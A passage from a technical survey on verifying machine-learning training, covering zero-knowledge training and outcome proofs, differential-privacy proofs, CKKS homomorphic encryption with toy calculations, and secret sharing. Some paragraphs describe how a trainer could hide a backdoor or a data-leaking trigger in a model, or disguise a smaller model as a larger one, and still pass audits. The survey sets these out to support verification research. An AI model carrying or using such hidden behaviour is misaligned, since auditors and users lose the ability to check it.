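In the worked example, the trainer waited for the verifier to choose random numbers, called challenges. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange by having the trainer compute each challenge as a hash of all the messages so far, which stops it from choosing a challenge that suits it. The trainer can then send the whole proof in one message that anyone can check later. In an interactive proof, only the person who chose the challenges has reason to be convinced, because others might suspect that the two sides agreed on them beforehand.

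Without a dialogue, a dishonest trainer can try again in private until a hash happens to give it a lucky challenge. In the toy field, with odds of about 4%, it would succeed after roughly 25 attempts. The soundness error must therefore be so small that no feasible number of attempts would help. Liao and colleagues bound theirs by

$$\frac{m\,d_{\max}}{|\mathbb F|}+\frac{C}{|\mathbb F|}+\varepsilon_{\text{binding}}$$

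The first term is the sumcheck bound, $C$ is the number of values a lookup checks, and $\varepsilon_{\text{binding}}$ is the chance that the trainer opens a commitment falsely. Even with a trillion lookups, the second term is below $10^{-63}$. In practice, the system's security depends on the last term.

Proving training requires little communication compared with computation. A trainer could send Kaizen's proof over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about an eighth of a second. VeriLoRA's commitments are much larger, and the largest set would take about 19 seconds to send. Checking can also take longer than the published figures suggest. In tests by Xia and colleagues, checking VeriLoRA took 14 to 31% as long as proving, and the longest step on the 13-billion-parameter model took 47 seconds to check.

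The type of commitment affects both the prover and the verifier. On one transformer block, switching from elliptic-curve to hash-based commitments made the proof about seven times as large but cut the checking time by about 60% and the proving time by a third. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the commitment was not the only cause of these differences.

The choice of commitment scheme also affects the proof's assumptions. Pedersen and Hyrax commitments rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and Fiat–Shamir relies on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers. Some alternatives, such as the KZG scheme that VFT can use for its dataset quotas, give very short openings but, unlike Hyrax, need a trusted setup. Somebody has to generate the public parameters from a secret number and then destroy the number, because anyone who kept it could forge openings.

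A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and so forge proofs whose security depends on that being hard. It would not reveal the tables behind old Pedersen commitments, because the random $r$ makes every possible table equally consistent with the published value. A proof reliably dated to before such machines existed would remain trustworthy. Later proofs would need hash-based or lattice-based commitments, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum attack.

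The last assumption is that the equations describe the training that the parties agreed on, and that the software checks all of them. If an equation is missing, a mathematically sound proof can support a false conclusion. Xia and colleagues found this problem in the reworked version of zkLLM that they used for their software improvements. The program rejected shortened inputs and corrupted intermediate values, but no check connected the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof with altered weights still passed.

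## Can a proof about the finished model replace a proof of every step?

At two minutes a step, proving a fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps would occupy one GPU for two weeks. A trainer can instead use the same techniques to prove a weaker statement about only the final weights $\theta_T$. Proving time then depends on the size of the model and of the test, not on the number of training steps. But such a proof cannot show that the trainer left certain data out, even with better cryptography.

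### Commit first, then choose the test

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, proves an outcome claim about a language model in a fixed order.

1. The auditor chooses a measure $\mathcal L$ and a range of acceptable values. The trainer turns the architecture and the measure into equations.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences $S$ and sends them over.
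4. The trainer runs the committed model on $S$, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that the result is $v$.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if $v$ lies in the agreed range.

If the auditor sent the sequences before the trainer committed, the proof would be worth very little. The trainer could train the model further on those sequences until it memorized them, commit to that version, and truthfully prove an excellent score.

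Committing first protects only against tuning that happens after the auditor picks the test. If the sequences come from a public benchmark, the trainer may have trained on them before committing, so the auditor needs text that the trainer could not have obtained. Anyone who reads the certificate later must also trust that the auditor chose $S$ after the commitment and did not leak it. A dated public commitment, followed by a random draw that anyone can repeat from a pool of fresh text, would reduce how much readers have to trust the auditor.

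The default measure is the model's loss in predicting the next token. By changing only the last part of the equations, the auditor can ask for something else. A fairness check, for instance, proves the gap between the losses on two groups of texts:

$$v=\mathcal L(\theta;S_0)-\mathcal L(\theta;S_1)$$

Choosing the acceptable range takes some care. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 nats. A limit of 1.1 nats would separate the model before this training from the model after it. But the loss on the kind of text the model originally learned from rose from 1.19 to 1.63 nats, and an auditor who tested only biomedical text would miss that increase.

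### What the timings cover

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof takes under half a second, and the proofs are about 17 to 20 mebibytes. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds.

Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing each kind of operation on made-up integer tables with the right dimensions, then adding up the times according to how often each operation occurs in a model. For the comparison across model sizes, they estimated part of the time for the nonlinear operations from measured curves. They did not time a complete proof for a real trained model, and such a proof could be slower or run out of memory.

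The proving times also exclude the time to commit to the weights, which was 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models. Commitment time grows by 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or to about half an hour for 13 billion. The trainer commits to the weights only once per model and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

All the timings are for a single text of 512 tokens. Softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time in the smaller models, and the time it takes depends on the number of pairs of tokens in the text. A text of 4,096 tokens has 64 times as many pairs, so if the time rises in proportion, 30 seconds of softmax becomes 32 minutes. Proving a test of 1,000 short texts, at 50 seconds each, would take about 14 hours unless the trainer can share work between them.

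Liang and colleagues point out that their system, zkLLMPoT, certifies a far larger model in less time than earlier systems need to prove one training iteration of a small one. Most of the time saved comes from leaving out the training, since zkLLMPoT proves one forward pass, while systems such as Kaizen prove a whole training step.

### Proving that the model is near the optimum

The loss on a few test sequences doesn't connect the model to any training data. In 2025, Tan, Gascón and colleagues made that connection without proving each training step. They prove "optimum vicinity", which means the trained model lies within a stated distance of the mathematically best model for the committed dataset. Their method applies to models whose training is a convex problem, such as logistic regression.

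A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, it has exactly one lowest point $\theta^*$, and the slope at any other point limits how far away that point can be:

$$\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\nabla F(\theta)\rVert}{\mu}$$

For example, $F(\theta)=(\theta-3)^2$ has its minimum at 3 and $\mu=2$. At $\theta=3.01$ the slope is 0.02, so the minimum is at most $0.02/2=0.01$ away. A verifier can compute this bound from the slope and $\mu$ without knowing where the minimum is. The trainer therefore needs to prove only one gradient over the whole committed dataset, however many steps training took.

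The dataset determines the lowest point, $\theta^*$, so the trainer gains little by choosing a convenient random seed or order of data. Whatever steps the trainer took, a model that passes can differ from the correct one only by the permitted distance. For a convex model, this may be a better guarantee than a transcript of the steps. However, one extra record among a million moves $\theta^*$ very slightly, and if the permitted distance is larger than that movement, a model trained with the extra record will also pass.

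This argument fails for neural networks for several reasons. Their loss has many low points, as well as flat places that are not low points, so a small slope no longer shows that the model is near the best one. The best model is also not unique, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. This leaves "distance from the optimum" without a clear meaning. Developers also often stop training a language model while its loss is still falling and the slope is not close to zero.

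Even if someone solved these problems, the saving might disappear for pretraining. A language model typically sees most of its pretraining data about once, so computing one gradient over the whole dataset, with a forward and a backward pass for every token, takes roughly as much computation as the entire run.

A certificate for a neural network has to prove a weaker property than optimality. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies how well a finished model should generalize (perform on data it has not seen), relative to a committed training dataset. In one intended use, a developer checks its own candidate models for overfitting. The certificate's soundness in that use depends on honest training, which an outside verifier cannot assume.

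### Why differential privacy needs a proof of the run

Some properties do not belong to the finished model at all. Differential privacy, the guarantee that limits what anyone can infer about a single record, is a property of the training procedure. A procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $R$ of possible results,

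$$\Pr[A(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in R]+\delta$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that one person's data hardly change the probability of any result. The definition compares the probabilities of all the models that the procedure might have produced, but an auditor with one finished model has only one sample. Access to the training program is also insufficient if the auditor can only run it and inspect its output. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a training program that outputs its training dataset instead of the normal result when a hidden trigger is activated, so an auditor who never activates the trigger won't detect the problem.

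Attacks on a finished model can still expose a violation, but Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues point out in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024) that they give only a lower bound on the privacy loss. A failed attack may just have been weak. The researchers propose instead that the trainer produce a cryptographic certificate during training.

The usual private training method, DP-SGD, first calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $b$ examples in a batch. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds random noise $z$, and updates the weights with the average:

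$$\tilde g=\frac1b\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

A proof of differentially private training has to cover the gradient clipping and the added noise at every step, so the work of proving again grows with the length of the run. Confidential-DPproof, now mainly of historical interest, needed about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, according to Liang and colleagues, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

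*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each step separately and merges the proofs recursively, as Kaizen does. Each step's proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the trainer calculated and shrank the gradients correctly, and that it added the declared noise and updated the weights. The noise must come from a seed the trainer cannot influence, because otherwise the trainer could try thousands of seeds and keep one that gave almost no noise. The final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes a few milliseconds to check.

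Making the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues list 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters, with memory as the main limit. At 8.5 seconds each, a batch of 256 examples would take 36 minutes. Xia and colleagues group VeriDP with proofs of a property, but it also covers the gradients and the updates, so it is close to a full trajectory proof and needs similar computing resources.

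Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that with Confidential-DPproof, a participant could weaken the noise in early rounds, compensate later, and still pass the final check. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of Confidential-DPproof as one circuit that encodes the entire run, because a step without the required noise should make that proof fail. VeriDP does have other advantages. It can identify the faulty step, its proof stays small however long the run is, and people other than the original auditor can check it.

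Convex models are again an exception. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives a method for training them privately, and verifying the privacy guarantee takes less computation than producing it. With a million records and at most a million parameters, verification needs a million gradients, while the fastest known training method needs about a billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. For neural networks, one way to avoid the computation that a purely cryptographic proof requires is to rely partly on trusted hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a protected processor monitor DP-SGD on ordinary GPUs.

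### Prove the run once, answer questions later

ZKAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, lets auditors ask questions after a provider has proved its training. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the value of a function of their choice, such as one that counts the records from one country or looks for a particular photograph in the dataset. The provider computes the function privately and, as Balan and colleagues explain, releases the answer with another proof that it is correct.

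This arrangement requires the full training proof, but only once. Liang and colleagues report that the proof takes 328 seconds per iteration to generate for an image network with 3.5 million parameters, and that the result is about 9 kilobytes and takes 6 milliseconds to check. (They also describe ZKAudit as requiring an auditor who can see or rerun the training, which conflicts with the account in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* and seems inconsistent with such a small proof.) The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to ask, and later answers can take little computation because they don't repeat the training proof. But nothing in the design makes the training proof practical for a large language model.

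### Two models with the same score

Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model on school textbooks. Company A uses only licensed books. Company B adds books from a publisher that refused permission. Both commit to their weights, receive the same test sequences, and prove a loss of 0.99 on them.

The auditor can't use the proofs to tell the two companies apart. The statements proved differ only in their commitments, which hide the weights. Both companies have truthfully proved that their models reach 0.99, so the defect is in the statement, and a stronger proof system wouldn't fix it.

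The auditor could test the model on pages from the forbidden books, since an unusually low loss on a page suggests that the model has memorized it. Liang and colleagues support this kind of check. A low loss would justify further questions, but a normal loss proves little, because training on a page once may not visibly change the loss, and a trainer who expected the check could have trained the model to do badly on those pages before committing to it. The auditor also has to own the books and send the pages to the company under suspicion, which needs them to make the proof.

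With ZKAudit's approach, Company B would have to commit to a dataset and prove that training on it produced the weights. If the company had trained on the forbidden books, it couldn't complete the proof without including them in the dataset, where a query would find them. A search for identical text would find only exact copies, though, and miss paraphrases. The base model may also have been trained on the books before fine-tuning began, so a proof of exclusion has to cover that model's training as well.

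An outcome proof is well suited to claims about measured performance, such as that a model reached a given score on medical questions or that its losses on two dialects differ by less than a stated amount. How useful the result is still depends on how well the test represents real use. The proof is also much stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't, because a low score may only mean that the auditor used the wrong prompts.

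Testing the finished model can't rule out a planted behaviour, for a similar reason. A backdoor might respond to only one of the about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the trainer has to commit to the model before the test, it can't remove the backdoor for the test, but the test is so unlikely to find the backdoor that the trainer doesn't need to remove it. Su and colleagues point out that a provider can skip work or alter chosen behaviours and still preserve the watermarks that a customer placed in the data.

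An outcome proof also cannot establish how much computation the training used. *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that rules for the most capable models increasingly depend on total training compute, which developers report themselves. Two models can reach the same loss with very different amounts of computation, for instance if one learned from the outputs of a larger model. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold could therefore prove its score truthfully and still understate the compute.

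Even a model's declared size can overstate how much it calculates. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. In a transformer, each block adds its result to its input, so a block whose output weights are all zero leaves the input unchanged. A network with 60 such blocks out of 80 would pass as an 80-block model while calculating only what a 20-block model does.

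## What does homomorphic encryption protect, and what does it leave unchecked?

Homomorphic encryption lets a customer hide data from the trainer, whereas a trainer that makes a zero-knowledge proof can read the data and hides them from the verifier. For example, a hospital could encrypt its patient records, send them to a cloud company, and receive an encrypted model that only the hospital can decrypt. The company learns almost nothing about the records if it follows its instructions, but the encryption doesn't force it to train the model as instructed.

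### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Researchers who run neural networks on encrypted data mostly use CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song), an encryption scheme for approximate real numbers. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, each with thousands of coefficients, but a toy version that replaces each polynomial with a single whole number shows the principle.

Let the modulus be $q=100{,}003$, the secret key $s=7$ and the scale 1,000. To encrypt 2.5, the customer multiplies it by the scale to get $m=2{,}500$, picks a random number $a=41{,}000$ and a small random error $e=3$, and computes

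$$c_0=m+e-as \bmod q,\qquad c_1=a$$

This gives the ciphertext (15,512, 41,000). To decrypt it, the customer computes $c_0+c_1s \bmod q$, which is 2,503, and divides by the scale to get 2.503. With $a=63{,}000$ and $e=-2$, the number 1.2 becomes (60,213, 63,000). A server without the key can add the two ciphertexts half by half and get (75,725, 3,997). The customer decrypts this to 3.701, close to the true sum of 3.7.

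The small errors, which cryptographers call noise, make the scheme secure. Without them, anyone who knew what one ciphertext contained could solve for $s$. Noise and long polynomials turn finding the key into the "ring learning with errors" problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even on a quantum computer. CKKS leaves the noise in the result and treats it like a rounding error.

Multiplication takes more work because the product of two ciphertexts contains a term in $s^2$. The server needs a public evaluation key, made from an encrypted form of $s^2$, to turn the product back into an ordinary pair. This operation, called a key switch, accounts for much of the running time.

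As in any fixed-point multiplication, the product also includes the scale twice. The server divides by about 1,000 to restore the original scale, and the modulus shrinks by the same factor. A fresh ciphertext therefore has a huge modulus, the product of many primes, and each multiplication uses up one prime. The ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications left.

A polynomial with $N$ coefficients has room for $N/2$ separate numbers, in positions called slots. One addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once, which makes CKKS fast enough to be useful. The ciphertexts are large all the same. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus made of 32 primes. If the software stores each coefficient as one 8-byte integer per prime, a fresh ciphertext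 takes up

$$2\times 65{,}536\times 32\times 8\ \text{bytes}\approx 34\ \text{MB}$$

The ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and uses 1,024 bytes for each. An ordinary 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so encryption makes the data 256 times as large, and a 1-gigabyte dataset grows to 256 gigabytes even if every slot is filled. The customer can save space by sending the data at a lower level, but the server can then do fewer multiplications before it has to refresh the ciphertexts.

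### Why training is harder than inference

The slots of a ciphertext can't interact directly. To add the number in slot 1 to the number in slot 2, the server first has to rotate the ciphertext, which moves every number along by some positions and costs a key switch. A common way to multiply a matrix by a vector is therefore to store the matrix by its diagonals. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(5,6)$$

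The diagonals of $W$ are (1, 4) and (2, 3), and the second wraps around the edge of the matrix. The server multiplies the first by $x$ slot by slot and gets (5, 24). It multiplies the second by the rotated vector (6, 5) and gets (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), which is $Wx$.

In encrypted inference, the weights don't change, and they can stay unencrypted when the server owns the model, as it often does. A forward pass is still slow. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) ran a 20-layer image classifier on 512 encrypted images at once. The batch took about 76 minutes, or 8.86 seconds per image, and used 99 gigabytes of memory.

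In training, the weights depend on the secret data after the first update, so they must be encrypted too. The backward pass then needs the transpose of each encrypted matrix to carry the gradient back through a layer. In the small example, the transpose has the diagonals (1, 4) and (3, 2), and the second is (2, 3) rotated by one slot. Mihara's method uses such rotations to transpose a matrix without any multiplication. Each rotation still needs a key switch, so a layer stored as 16 diagonals needs 15 key switches.

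The server also cannot compute functions such as ReLU directly, because it can only add and multiply. Mihara replaces ReLU with $z^2+z$, which uses up a level each time it is applied.

Above all, training requires a long chain of multiplications, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, and this chain soon exhausts the ciphertext's levels. The server then has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. It first reinterprets the ciphertext under the original large modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus to the encrypted message. It then removes that multiple by evaluating, still under encryption, a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by the old modulus.

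Bootstrapping itself uses levels. In Mihara's set-up, it takes 15 of the 31, which leaves 16 for training. Pirillo and Colombo also point out in *ReBoot* (2025) that bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels but doesn't remove the accumulated noise.

### A small network trained under encryption

Some earlier systems avoided bootstrapping by sending ciphertexts back to the customer, who decrypted and re-encrypted them between updates. Pirillo and Colombo present ReBoot as the first system to train real-valued networks of several layers under CKKS without the customer's help. ReBoot shortens the chain of multiplications by giving each block of layers its own error signal, so gradients don't have to pass back through the whole network. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary 32-bit training on image and tabular data.

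Mihara's system, CKKS-TRAIN, trained a network with 6,832 parameters under encryption on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk to 196 pixels. Ten passes over 4,800 images, in 1,000 updates, took 2,967 seconds (about 49 minutes) on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The decrypted model classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. Both figures come from a single set of starting weights, so they don't show how much the gap varies from run to run.

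The run needed 4,000 bootstraps and 1.39 million key switches. In a timing test over the first 100 updates, each update took 2.67 seconds, including 1.86 seconds of bootstrapping. The same program ran 49 times slower on a 12-thread processor. Memory was tight even for this network. By the earlier calculation, each of the 35 rotation keys would take about 300 megabytes at full size, so Mihara kept only the levels that training uses to fit the job on a 24-gigabyte card.

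Without encryption, this training takes roughly two billion additions and multiplications, or about a second on a laptop, so the overhead factor is in the thousands. That is similar to the factor for zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA steps, but the network here is about 1,500 times smaller than even the early image networks that zkDL and Kaizen handled.

Mihara also tested ReBoot's released code on a CPU. One pass over 1,008 images took an hour, and Mihara estimates 48 hours for the full ten-pass job. These times aren't fairly comparable with those of a GPU program, and the security levels also differ. By Mihara's estimate, the best known attack on ReBoot's settings would take about $2^{121}$ operations, compared with $2^{129}$ for CKKS-TRAIN and a usual target of $2^{128}$. Neither attack is feasible today, but lower security generally makes a scheme faster.

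CKKS-TRAIN encrypts the images, labels, weights, gradients and optimizer state. The network's architecture, the batch schedule and the learning rate are public. Mihara assumes a semi-honest server and states that the system doesn't verify a malicious one. The 90.35% result is therefore evidence that an honest server can do the training, but the customer can't use it to check whether a particular server did.

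### How a wrong computation goes unnoticed

Suppose the hospital wants one update of a model with a single weight, $\hat y=wx$. The weight is 2, the only record is $x=3$, $y=12$, and the learning rate is 0.1. For the squared error $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the correct new weight is

$$w'=w-0.1\,x(wx-y)=2-0.1\times3\times(6-12)=3.8$$

The hospital encrypts $w$, $x$ and $y$ and expects an encryption of 3.8 back. A server that skips the computation could return the ciphertext of $w$ with cosmetic changes, and the hospital would decrypt 2. A malicious server could add a fake record, say $x=1$, $y=-20$. It doesn't need the secret key, because CKKS allows it to combine encrypted numbers with unencrypted ones. The fake record has a gradient of 22 and the genuine one has −18, which sum to 4, so the hospital decrypts $2-0.1\times4=1.6$.

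All three answers are well-formed ciphertexts that decrypt to plausible numbers. The hospital could reject the wrong ones only if it already knew the correct answer, which it is relying on the server to compute. The server can easily alter a result. In the earlier toy example, adding 5,000 to the first half of the ciphertext (75,725, 3,997) changes the decrypted value from 3.701 to 8.701.

Plain homomorphic encryption cannot provide evidence of training integrity, however fast or accurate it becomes, because a server that can compute on encrypted data can also alter that data. Testing the model on records the hospital kept back would still catch only crude cheating.

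Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, show that a cheating server can threaten confidentiality too. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext (0, 1) decrypts to $0+1\times s$, which is the secret key, so a customer who published the decrypted result would reveal the key. In practice the server rarely sees decrypted results, but it may see how the customer reacts. It can prepare a ciphertext whose noise overflows only for some keys, then watch whether the customer complains or asks for a second run. Repeating this reveals the key bit by bit, and researchers have found key-recovery attacks on all the major schemes. So a hospital that relies on encryption against a malicious server has to check the computation even if it cares only about privacy.

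### Hidden check values

One remedy is to mix the real data with values whose correct results the customer already knows. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to do this.

The first repeats each number across a group of slots. In a group of eight, four secret positions hold copies of the number and the other four hold random challenge values. The server can't see which is which and applies the same calculation to all of them. After decryption, the customer checks that the four challenges have the right results and that the four copies agree. To change the answer unnoticed, the server has to alter all four copies and none of the challenges, and it has a 1 in 70 chance of guessing the copies' positions. With 128 slots per group, the chance is about 1 in $10^{37}$.

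The second is a homomorphic authentication code. An ordinary authentication code is a tag that only someone with a secret key can make, and this kind survives calculation. The customer picks a secret point $\alpha$ and hides each number $m$ in a line that passes through $m$ at 0 and through a random value $r$ at $\alpha$. With $\alpha=5$, the number 7 might become $7+3X$, which is 22 at $\alpha$, and the number 4 might become $4+2X$, which is 14 there. The server encrypts nothing itself but multiplies the encrypted coefficients:

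$$(7+3X)(4+2X)=28+26X+6X^2$$

At $X=0$ this gives the answer, 28. At $X=5$ it gives 308, which matches the $22\times14$ that the customer calculated in advance. A server that changed 28 to 30 would also have to adjust the other coefficients to keep the value at $\alpha$ unchanged, and it doesn't know $\alpha$.

Chatel and colleagues report that verification adds less than 1× overhead to the original computation for a two-layer image classifier, and less than 3× for a disease prediction from genetic data. They also list machine-learning training among the five applications they tested. However, their encodings work with exact integers, as in the BFV and BGV schemes, and would need changes to handle the approximate numbers in CKKS.

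A long training run is also difficult to check because the customer has to know the correct results for the challenges, which means doing the whole calculation on them without encryption. This takes one training run on random numbers for the authentication code, and 64 for the repeated slots with 128 positions. A hospital that has the computing power for this could have trained its own model. The method makes more sense when several hospitals contribute data that none of them can see in full, or when another company that doesn't collude with the server can compute the challenge results, since the challenges contain no private data.

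The authentication code also grows. The product above has three coefficients, while each of its factors had two. In general, a calculation of degree $d$ produces $d+1$ ciphertexts. In a two-layer network with the activation $z^2+z$, each update raises the degree of the weights from $D$ to $5D+4$. Starting from 1, the degree is 9 after one update, 49 after two and about 19.5 million after ten. Chatel and colleagues can compress the final answer to two ciphertexts, but the server would first have to compute the full set. They can also lower the degree during the run, but only with the customer's help.

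The security argument assumes that the server never learns a decrypted result or whether a check passed. To guarantee this, the customer sends the same number of requests at regular intervals, some of them dummies. A customer who cancels the contract after a failed check breaks the assumption.

### Checksums for matrix products

Santriaji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DataSeal*, reduce the cost by adding secret checksums to matrices instead of repeating every number. Take the matrices from the earlier sumcheck example:

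$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The customer picks secret weights (2, 5), adds twice the first row of $A$ to five times the second, and attaches the result, (17, 24), as an extra row before encrypting. An honest server returns (253, 294) in that row. The customer checks that twice the first row of the answer plus five times the second gives the same numbers. If the server changes 50 to 51, the second number comes to 299 instead of 294, and the check fails.

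The same check passes if the server multiplies $A$ by a matrix other than $B$, since the extra row changes along with the rest. DataSeal therefore attaches a second extra row, a secret multiple of the first. The customer computes the correct result for this row beforehand, which requires knowing $B$. This is reasonable for inference with a public model, but in encrypted training $B$ is a weight matrix that changes at every step and the customer hasn't seen it.

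The printed verification procedure also seems to have a gap. It checks the second extra row against the precomputed result, and the main answer against the first extra row. A server could use the correct $B$ for the second row and a different $B$ for everything else, and both checks would pass. The customer can prevent this by also checking that the second row is the right multiple of the first.

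Two extra rows add about 0.2% to a matrix with 1,024 rows, and Santriaji and colleagues report that the overhead becomes almost negligible as matrices grow. They tested matrix operations and inference, not training. In their comparison, authentication codes required more than ten times as much computation as encryption alone, well above the figures that Chatel and colleagues give. The difference may come from how full the ciphertexts were, because repeating a number adds little computation when the copies go into slots that would otherwise be empty.

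### Proofs of the ciphertext arithmetic

The server can also produce a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the agreed operations to the encrypted inputs. With this proof, the customer doesn't have to repeat any calculation, and the server can add private inputs of its own, such as a secret model.

Viand and colleagues measured this on three small calculations with the BGV scheme, a relative of CKKS that works on integers. The table gives the server's time for the simplest and the most complex of them. The simplest multiplies two ciphertexts, and the most complex squares a difference, reduces the modulus and adds noise to hide the server's input.

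| Method | One multiplication | Squared difference | Customer's check of the squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted calculation alone | 0.002 s | 0.014 s | None |
| Groth16 proof | 196 s | 634 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio proof | 0.32 s | 443 s | 0.18 s |
| Aurora proof | 1,555 s | 5,028 s | 106 s |
| Bulletproofs proof | 7,570 s | 8,698 s | 576 s |
| Trusted processor | 0.15 s | 1.26 s | Not reported |

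For the squared difference, a Groth16 proof took about 45,000 times as long as the calculation it proved. It also needed almost 11 minutes of setup, which the two sides can reuse. Santriaji and colleagues measured a factor of only about 600 for the server's work in the proof-based approach, so the overhead depends heavily on the calculation.

Part of the overhead arises because Groth16 works modulo one prime of about 254 bits while the ciphertexts use other moduli, so the server has to prove each reduction separately. Viand and colleagues delay the reductions until a number is about to overflow, which saves a factor of four to eight. Key switching and bootstrapping also involve rounding, which is awkward to express in equations. Rinocchio handles ciphertext polynomials directly and is much faster on the plain multiplication, but it doesn't support the rounding.

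None of the three calculations is a training step. CKKS-TRAIN's run contains 1.39 million key switches on polynomials eight times as long. If each key switch took only as long to prove as the squared difference, the whole proof would take 28 years on the machine that Viand and colleagues used. Proof systems have improved since 2023 and a server could work on many parts at once, so 28 years is only a rough guide. But a proof of encrypted training is much further off than a proof of ordinary training, because the equations have to describe the encryption as well as the model.

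### Checks for the customer and checks for everyone

Hidden challenges, authentication codes and DataSeal's checksums all depend on secrets that only the customer holds. A regulator can't rely on them, even if the customer reveals the secrets after the run, because the customer and the provider could have fabricated the evidence together, as they could with an interactive proof.

A zero-knowledge proof of the ciphertext arithmetic can be public. With Groth16, someone other than the customer and server would have to run the trusted setup.

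Anyone with the ciphertexts and the evaluation keys can repeat the computation without learning the encrypted data. The arithmetic uses integers, so rounding need not make results differ between chips, as it does in ordinary training. In Mihara's test of one bootstrap, the GPU produced exactly the same ciphertext as the CPU. A second server could therefore check the first by looking for an exact match, but it would have to repeat all the encrypted work.

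Both public checks establish only that one ciphertext was correctly computed from others. Because only the customer can decrypt the ciphertexts, it could have encrypted different data from what it declared, or could show the regulator different weights from those it decrypted. To support a trajectory claim about the actual model, the customer would also have to prove that it encrypted the committed dataset and decrypted the final weights correctly.

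## What can several parties guarantee by training a model jointly?

In encrypted training, one server does all the work and can change the result unnoticed. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties, each holding only a meaningless fragment of every number. Three hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way without showing one another their records. Researchers have used the technique to study pay gaps in the wage data of 112,600 employees in greater Boston (Khan, Budzys and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: Wildest Dreams*). Its stronger forms also let the parties detect one another's mistakes and lies, which gives each party evidence of training integrity. People outside the group get no such evidence unless the parties produce it for them separately.

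### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose a hospital wants to split the number 7 between servers A and B, with all results modulo 101. It gives A a random number, 62, and gives B 46, because 62 + 46 = 108, which reduces to 7. Either share alone could belong to any secret. The hospital splits 5 into 81 and 25 in the same way. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares, without exchanging any messages with the other. A gets 143, which reduces to 42, and B gets 71. These add up to 113, which reduces to 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

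Multiplication does require the servers to exchange messages, because 7 × 5 includes products of A's share of one number and B's share of the other. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The servers hold shares of all three, so no server knows their values.

| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 7 | 62 | 46 |
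| $y$ | 5 | 81 | 25 |
| $a$ | 20 | 33 | 88 |
| $b$ | 9 | 50 | 60 |
| $c=ab$ | 180, or 79 | 14 | 65 |

The servers reveal the differences $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$. For $d$, A announces 62 − 33 = 29 and B announces 46 − 88 = −42, which gives −13. In the same way they find that $e$ is −4. These numbers disclose nothing about 7 and 5, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the servers use them only once. Since $x=a+d$ and $y=b+e$,

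$$xy=c+db+ea+de$$

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, and A also adds $de=52$. A gets 14 − 650 − 132 + 52 = −716, which is 92 modulo 101. B gets 65 − 780 − 352 = −1,067, which is 44. The two shares add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101.

The triples don't depend on the data, so a dealer who doesn't collude with either server can prepare them in advance. The servers can also do this themselves, using more resource-intensive cryptography.

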